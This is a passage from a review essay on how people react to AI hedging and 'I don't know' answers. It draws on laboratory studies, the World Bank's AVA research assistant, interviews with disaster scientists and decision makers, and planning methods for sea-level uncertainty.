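Studies also disagree about whether hedging helps people get more answers right. Kim and colleagues found that it did, but *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. A likely explanation is that doubt helps only people who can find a better answer, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly could not do. Web access is not always enough. One of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions wrong.

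Nahar and colleagues' participants disliked refusals, while some of Wolczynski and colleagues' participants took more advice from an AI that abstained. Both results can hold, because people can dislike a refusal and still use the next piece of advice. The studies also differed in what people knew beforehand. Nahar and colleagues' AI refused without warning, whereas Wolczynski and colleagues' participants had read about and understood their system's policy. Wolczynski and colleagues found the increase only among people who thought they knew the subject. A council usually includes people who think they know the subject and people who don't, so opposite reactions could again cancel out in the average.

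The largest disagreement is about whether people rely on AI too much or too little. Marcoccia and colleagues found people adopting wrong answers wholesale, although they note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the answers of an AI that they knew had been right about 76% of the time. Most of them would probably have done better by copying it. (The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants.)

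The order of events may explain part of this. Those participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, as did the self-perceived experts who rejected most of the advice about their finances. The people with film questions did not have to answer first. Someone who hasn't yet chosen an answer has nothing to defend and may accept the first plausible one offered. The order can't be the whole explanation, because the less confident participants in the finance experiment also chose first and then accepted most of the advice. Still, a council could, with little effort, guard against adopting its advisor's figure by writing down what it thinks, including what it thinks nobody knows, before it asks.

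Explaining why an AI is uncertain has had less effect than one might expect. Nahar and colleagues' participants found occasional refusals more acceptable when they were given a reason, but that is a measure of satisfaction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence in their decisions nor their reported reliance on the AI. They were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so people seem to notice how sure an AI is more readily than why it is unsure. In the barrier decision, however, the reason for the uncertainty is what the council could act on.

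### Known answers and small stakes

The researchers know the answers to almost all of these tasks, so they can easily score appropriate reliance by checking whether participants follow right answers and reject wrong ones. Nobody can score a council's reliance on advice about the ice cliffs that way. The council would be relying on the advisor well if it believed the statement that no probability is defensible, stopped looking for one, and chose a plan that does not need one. None of the experiments offered participants such a plan.

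The refusals were also all about questions that someone could have answered, so participants who asked elsewhere after a refusal, or ignored it and guessed, were often acting sensibly. A council that asks elsewhere about the ice cliffs will sooner or later find a consultant or another AI willing to supply a number. Shopping around like this could undo the benefit of an honest refusal, but researchers have barely studied it.

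Most participants were online workers who were paid a few dollars and never used the AI again. The "experts" in Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment were people who considered themselves highly skilled in finance, and the whole experiment took about 15 minutes. People who use an advisor for months see how often it is right, which may affect them more than anything it says about its confidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that real conversations also contain many signals at once, including explanations, citations and hedges. Researchers have mostly measured the effects of these signals one at a time.

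Responsibility is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Ten cents per question was enough to raise the share of declined questions from 2% to 8% among people with access to an AI. A councillor who has to defend a sea wall in public might therefore be much more willing to say "we don't know". But the councillor might also welcome a number from the AI to point to if the wall turns out to be too low.

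## Field studies and interviews with policy professionals

Most of the experiments on AI advice took minutes, and nobody's job depended on the answers. Studies of people who advise or decide for a living avoid these problems and show how people respond to "I don't know" when they have a report to finish, but they give researchers much less control.

### An advisor that stops at the edge of its library

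The World Bank developed AVA (short for "AI + Verified Analysis"), a research assistant for people who work on public policy and international development. It answers questions using a library of over 4,000 World Bank reports and links its claims to the pages they came from. If the reports don't support an answer, it replies "I don't know", gives a short reason and suggests other ways to ask.

A separate model checks each draft answer sentence by sentence to determine whether AVA should abstain. It scores *coverage*, the share of claims that some document directly supports, and *agreement*, how consistent the sources are with one another. If either score is too low, AVA abstains.

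Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from AVA*, describe a five-month deployment of AVA in 2025 to more than 2,200 people in 116 countries. About 95% of them worked outside the World Bank, for example in governments, universities and charities. The researchers, who had helped to build AVA, combined its logs with surveys and 20 interviews.

The researchers also gave AVA and two commercial systems the same 300 policy documents and 92 questions, a few of which were unrelated to the documents. AVA declined 11 questions (about 12%), including all the unrelated ones. Google's NotebookLM declined about 3%, and Perplexity declined none. When asked for a pizza recipe, Perplexity wrote one and cited World Bank documents as sources for the yeast and flour.

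### Gaps in the library and gaps in knowledge

At first, AVA's library held about 50 reports, and AVA abstained on 40% to 70% of questions. On 9 July, the developers expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports, and the abstention rate fell below 10% and stayed there. Neither the threshold for answering nor the state of knowledge about development policy had changed, so most of the earlier abstentions must have come from gaps in the library.

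The developers treated AVA's abstentions as a sign that they should add reports, but some users took them as a sign that research was missing. One researcher told the interviewer that "I don't know" was half of the answer he was looking for. Users could safely infer a research gap from an abstention only if the World Bank had published everything worth knowing on the subject. For example, if a city asked about its storm surges, AVA might abstain because the harbour authority's tide record is not in a World Bank report.

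AVA's answers can mislead in the opposite way. Users asked questions that no report can settle, such as how labour regulations should evolve after the pandemic. A high coverage score shows that a document supports a claim, but not that the claim is well founded. If several reports repeat a sea-level projection from one family of models, both scores could be high, and AVA would give the city that projection with accurate citations.

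AVA may abstain if the reports contradict each other, but Karnatak and colleagues also say the checking model flags and explains conflicts. The explanation would be the most useful of these responses for questions about the Antarctic ice cliffs, on which glaciologists disagree.

### How users reacted to "I don't know"

Most interviewees welcomed AVA's abstentions. One said that AVA was credible because it did not make things up, and another complained that general-purpose chatbots always seem to have an answer. Some people rephrased a question until AVA answered it, which is sensible if the first wording was poor but could also lead AVA to answer a question it was right to decline.

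Two participants saw abstention as a limitation. One said that if AVA kept replying "I don't know", "I'm just going to go and use Google." Another participant found the phrase rude. As in the laboratory, people could dislike a refusal and still value the system, but in the field they could also turn to other tools, and some did.

One user proposed replacing "I don't know" with "I am still learning about this." That might work when a report is missing, but for the ice cliffs it would lead users to expect an answer that may not arrive in time. Karnatak and colleagues suggest a more useful change, an *intelligent handoff*, in which the system explains why it can't answer, recommends a type of tool that might, and writes a better question for the user to ask it. This would help someone whose question falls outside the library, but if nobody can answer the question, it would only encourage the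 council to keep trying tools until one gives a number.

### Whether AVA saved time

Of 118 users who answered the final survey's questions about AVA, 82% agreed that its answers were accurate and trustworthy, and 89% would recommend it. They were volunteers who were still interested enough to reply. About 73% of all users had only one session, and users who left after AVA abstained a few times were probably less likely to fill in a survey or agree to an interview.

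The researchers also randomly assigned 2,212 of the 2,764 registrants to get access to AVA at once and put the other 552 on a waiting list. In the final survey, people with access reported saving about 0.6 to 0.8 fewer hours per week through AI than those on the waiting list, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the question covered all AI tools, and 80% of those still waiting had used another AI service in the past week, so this was partly a comparison between AVA and its competitors. The result is also hard to trust because only 11% of people with access completed the survey, compared with 22% of those on the waiting list.

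The paper's headline figure, a saving of 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, comes from comparing people who returned to AVA with people who used it once. The published regression implies the following averages, which are given as ranges because people chose from broad categories.

| Users | Weekly hours saved by AI, first survey | Weekly hours saved by AI, final survey |
|---|---|---|
| One session with AVA | 4.9–9.0 | 2.2–4.2 |
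| Several sessions | 5.5–9.7 | 4.6–8.1 |

The gap in the final column is 2.4 to 3.9 hours, but both groups reported saving less time than before. Returning users reported a smaller fall, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. People who found AI useful may also have been more likely to return.

The study does not show whether AVA's users made better decisions. They credited AVA with helping them prepare for United Nations meetings and finish a long-delayed manuscript, but the researchers did not track the results of any policy informed by its advice.

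### What scientists and decision makers want from each other

AVA's users wanted a refusal to come with a next step. Decision makers want much the same from scientists who tell them about uncertainty, according to interviews in *From scientific models to decisions* (Dhungana, Doyle and colleagues, 2025). The interviews were with 15 people who make decisions about natural disasters in New Zealand and 17 scientists who model floods, earthquakes and other hazards.

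The scientists talked mostly about where uncertainty comes from, such as guessing the shape of a riverbed between two measured points, while the decision makers wanted to know what difference the uncertainty made. One decision maker thought a plus-or-minus figure would have been less useful than knowing what the model was built on, such as an old elevation map when a better survey existed. The same person recalled receiving water depth maps and being told that the model left out sea walls. A planner who knows this can suspect that the mapped depths behind the walls are too high, which a margin of error would not show.

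Other decision makers wanted numbers. One needed scientists to commit to something like 40% or 80%, but would also have accepted "we don't know what's going on" followed by a best guess. That format is risky for a question like the ice cliffs, because a busy official would probably remember only the guess, as with the IPCC's 1995 statement on Antarctica.

Numbers also caused confusion. One decision maker remembered scientists saying, after the 2011 earthquakes, that there was "a 40% chance that this will recur" or that it was a once-in-40-years event. These claims are very different, since a once-in-40-years event has about a 2.5% chance of happening in any one year. The scientists may have mentioned two separate facts that the listener merged, but either way the listener was left without usable information.

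Some scientists did not tell decision makers about some of the uncertainty in their work. One said that the uncertainty in their models was too complex to try to explain to any decision maker, and that hearing about it could make people stop believing the results altogether. Dhungana and colleagues warn that decision makers may see this silence as a lack of transparency. The interviews support the advice to describe what a model omits, since this requires no statistics and decision makers asked for it.

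Both groups liked scenarios. One decision maker described taking a best case and a worst case from a flood model and combining them with local experience. This avoids false precision, but the real outcome could be worse than the model's worst case if the model leaves out a process such as the collapse of ice cliffs.

The interviews cannot show how often such misunderstandings happen. The researchers found participants through personal referrals, in one country and one field, and interviewed the two groups a year apart about their general experience. They did not test how a decision maker understood a particular scientist's message.

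### Planning methods in use

Robust decision making and adaptive pathways should suit people who want to know what uncertainty means in practice, because both describe the conditions under which a plan stops working. Planners use both. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) mapped 355 studies and assessed 238 of them in detail, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk. The applications include coasts, farming and urban drainage. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* includes case studies of robust decision making for the Colorado River and at a large water supplier in Southern California, which used it to choose triggers for later action.

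A count of applications does not show whether officials understood the analysis or built anything different because of it. RAND's work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which served about 800,000 people in Southern California, comes closer to testing this. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) summarises workshops at which RAND discussed climate uncertainty with the agency. RAND held four workshops and presented an analysis based on robust decision making at the last. Its researchers also helped the agency develop adaptive policies and fit them into its long-range planning. The method was therefore used in real planning, but analysts who worked on the plan are not neutral judges of their influence, and the agency might have adapted without them.

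Running four workshops and simulating thousands of futures is a lot of work for a small town. RAND later tried a lighter version, and *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* (Groves, Bloom and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated it in the foothills of California's Sierra Nevada. In the eastern part of the study area, plans ran into trouble under conditions only slightly drier than the historical record, even with new water supplies. More efficient water use and extra storage reduced the risk. A council can act on this finding without knowing how likely those drier conditions are.

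The hard part of adaptive pathways seems to come after the planning. Practitioners in flood management report that the method helps win political support for keeping options open and leads decision makers to modify their plans. They also report trouble detecting a turning point early enough when natural variation is large, and keeping local authorities and companies committed. Both problems would make a city more likely to raise its flood wall too late. If the local sea level varies by several centimetres from year to year, the council could spend years arguing about whether the sea has really reached the trigger level.

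New Zealand planners have used adaptive pathways for about a decade. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (2025) reviews that experience and reports that concrete action ahead of climate damage is still hard to achieve. This is not clear evidence against the method, because action might have been rarer without it. But a council can adopt a pathway plan, feel that it has dealt with the problem, and never buy the land needed for the next section of a protective wall.

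Nobody can yet judge plans like these by their final results, since the wall may not need raising until 2070. Researchers could instead check earlier steps, such as whether a city funded its tide gauges, reserved the land and reviewed the trigger on schedule. They could also ask councillors a year later what conditions would make their plan fail.

### Building the model with AI

Much of the work in these methods comes at the start, when analysts turn what residents and officials tell them into a model. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, could produce a first draft. In their procedure, the AI turns a description into a list of decisions, goals and uncertainties, adds the viewpoints of different groups, combines these into one model and writes the code. People check and correct each step.

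The researchers used two invented problems. In one, a town earns money from activities that pollute a lake, and pollution above a certain level damages the lake irreversibly. In the other, a wind-power company must decide how to bid in an electricity market. For the market problem, the AI received either a full description or a short one that left out many details, as a resident's description might. The table shows how many of the intended deep uncertainties the AI listed, averaged over four runs.

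| Description | First draft | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Lake, full | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Market, full | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Market, short | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

With the short description, people had to correct the first step 4.5 times on average. The code also contained mistakes, including a wrong threshold for irreversible damage to the lake. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

The zero is partly unfair to the AI, because the researchers counted a draft as correct only if it matched the problem they had in mind, which nobody could fully deduce from the short description. In one run, the AI suggested treating long-term changes in some quantities as deeply uncertain, but the researchers had decided to hold those quantities constant and had it remove the suggestion. They also rejected a slower version of ChatGPT because it kept adding things that the description did not mention.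 In real planning, some of those additions might be things the city had overlooked.

Omitting an uncertainty at this stage does lasting damage, because robust decision making can explore only the inputs in the model. If a city describes its barrier problem briefly and the AI fills in a fixed rate of ice loss, the analysts could run 10,000 futures without ever testing an ice-sheet collapse. The council would then hear that its wall had survived all of them. Analysts can guard against this simply by asking the AI to list everything it held constant and having a glaciologist read the list before anyone runs the model.

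No residents or officials took part in the tests, so the hope that AI will make it easier for them to participate is untested. AI could have the opposite effect if people accept a polished draft and stop mentioning what they don't know.

### Uncertainties that numbers miss

Someone also has to decide what the model should count as a good result. If it measures flood damage by property prices, it will count the loss of a poor district as small. Better forecasts would not settle whether that is acceptable, and the council would not learn from a percentage that the question exists.

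Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, argue that AI systems for professionals should convey deep and irreducible uncertainty. They distinguish gaps in knowledge from *hermeneutic* uncertainty, which includes ethical uncertainty and arises because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. They think Knight's division between risk and uncertainty misses hermeneutic uncertainty, which concerns whether probability is a suitable way to frame the judgment at all.

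Their main example is a patient who often visits a doctor with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. An AI could give probabilities for illnesses and leave the doctor with the harder questions of whether to ask about abuse, what to write in the record, and whether doing either could endanger the patient. Delacroix and colleagues suggest that the AI could instead point out that the pattern of visits warrants attention to the family and more time for the patient's story. They argue that such a remark broadens the doctor's attention, whereas a number directs it to one variable. Doctors who see only numbers may gradually lose the skill of noticing what the numbers leave out.

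In Flynn's interview *Beyond Quantification* (2026), Delacroix argues that software designers cannot settle the wording in advance because professional norms vary and change. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when and how an AI should raise such a concern. Delacroix imagines a family doctor flagging an answer that dangerously left out key diagnostic tools, then working out with colleagues how the AI should signal that an answer is incomplete. The paper also proposes a category for uncertainty that resists quantification, which is close to the statement of ignorance that an advisor needs for the ice cliffs.

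Some evidence suggests that AI systems settle such questions too early. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), an exploratory study of ambiguous social situations, describes language models settling on one account of what other people intended. The study examined only the models' responses, with one researcher doing most of the coding, and did not test whether users believed them.

The obvious objection to unquantified doubt is that it is hard to check. Anyone can later check the calibration of an advisor that states probabilities, but no later event can disprove a remark that family circumstances may deserve attention. A developer could train a model to add such a remark to every answer, and users would soon learn to skip it. Review by colleagues helps only partly, because a whole profession can overlook the same thing.

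Some checks don't require a probability. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests whether language models keep expressions of doubt when they rewrite medical text. The most common error was dropping the doubt, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia", even though the models could often recognise the doubt when asked directly. The rewritten versions still scored about 82% on a standard measure of text similarity, so that measure would not have caught the problem. A city could run the same kind of check on an AI summary of a glaciologist's report.

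Graders can also assess whether a doubt is specific. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 2 points out of 5 for generic advice to consult a doctor and 3 for naming the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray. For full marks, the AI must separate what is established, probable, possible and unresolved. Where relevant, it must also suggest a sensible next step or explain why nobody can currently resolve the matter. This last requirement comes close to the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Graders would need to know the subject well to apply it, because a confident explanation of why nothing more can be known may be false.

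Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, use examples from the history of measuring the speed of light to argue that investigating the uncertainty in a measurement is valuable even when it does not produce a number. The same could be true when a council asks what its flood model leaves out, provided someone investigates the question instead of offering a stock phrase about complexity.

Delacroix and colleagues propose a research agenda but report no trial of it. Their example suggests how to run one. Researchers could give doctors records of past consultations, some from patients whose abuse later came to light, and add the remark about family circumstances for half of the doctors. They could then count how often the remark led doctors to ask about abuse, both when they should have and when there was none.
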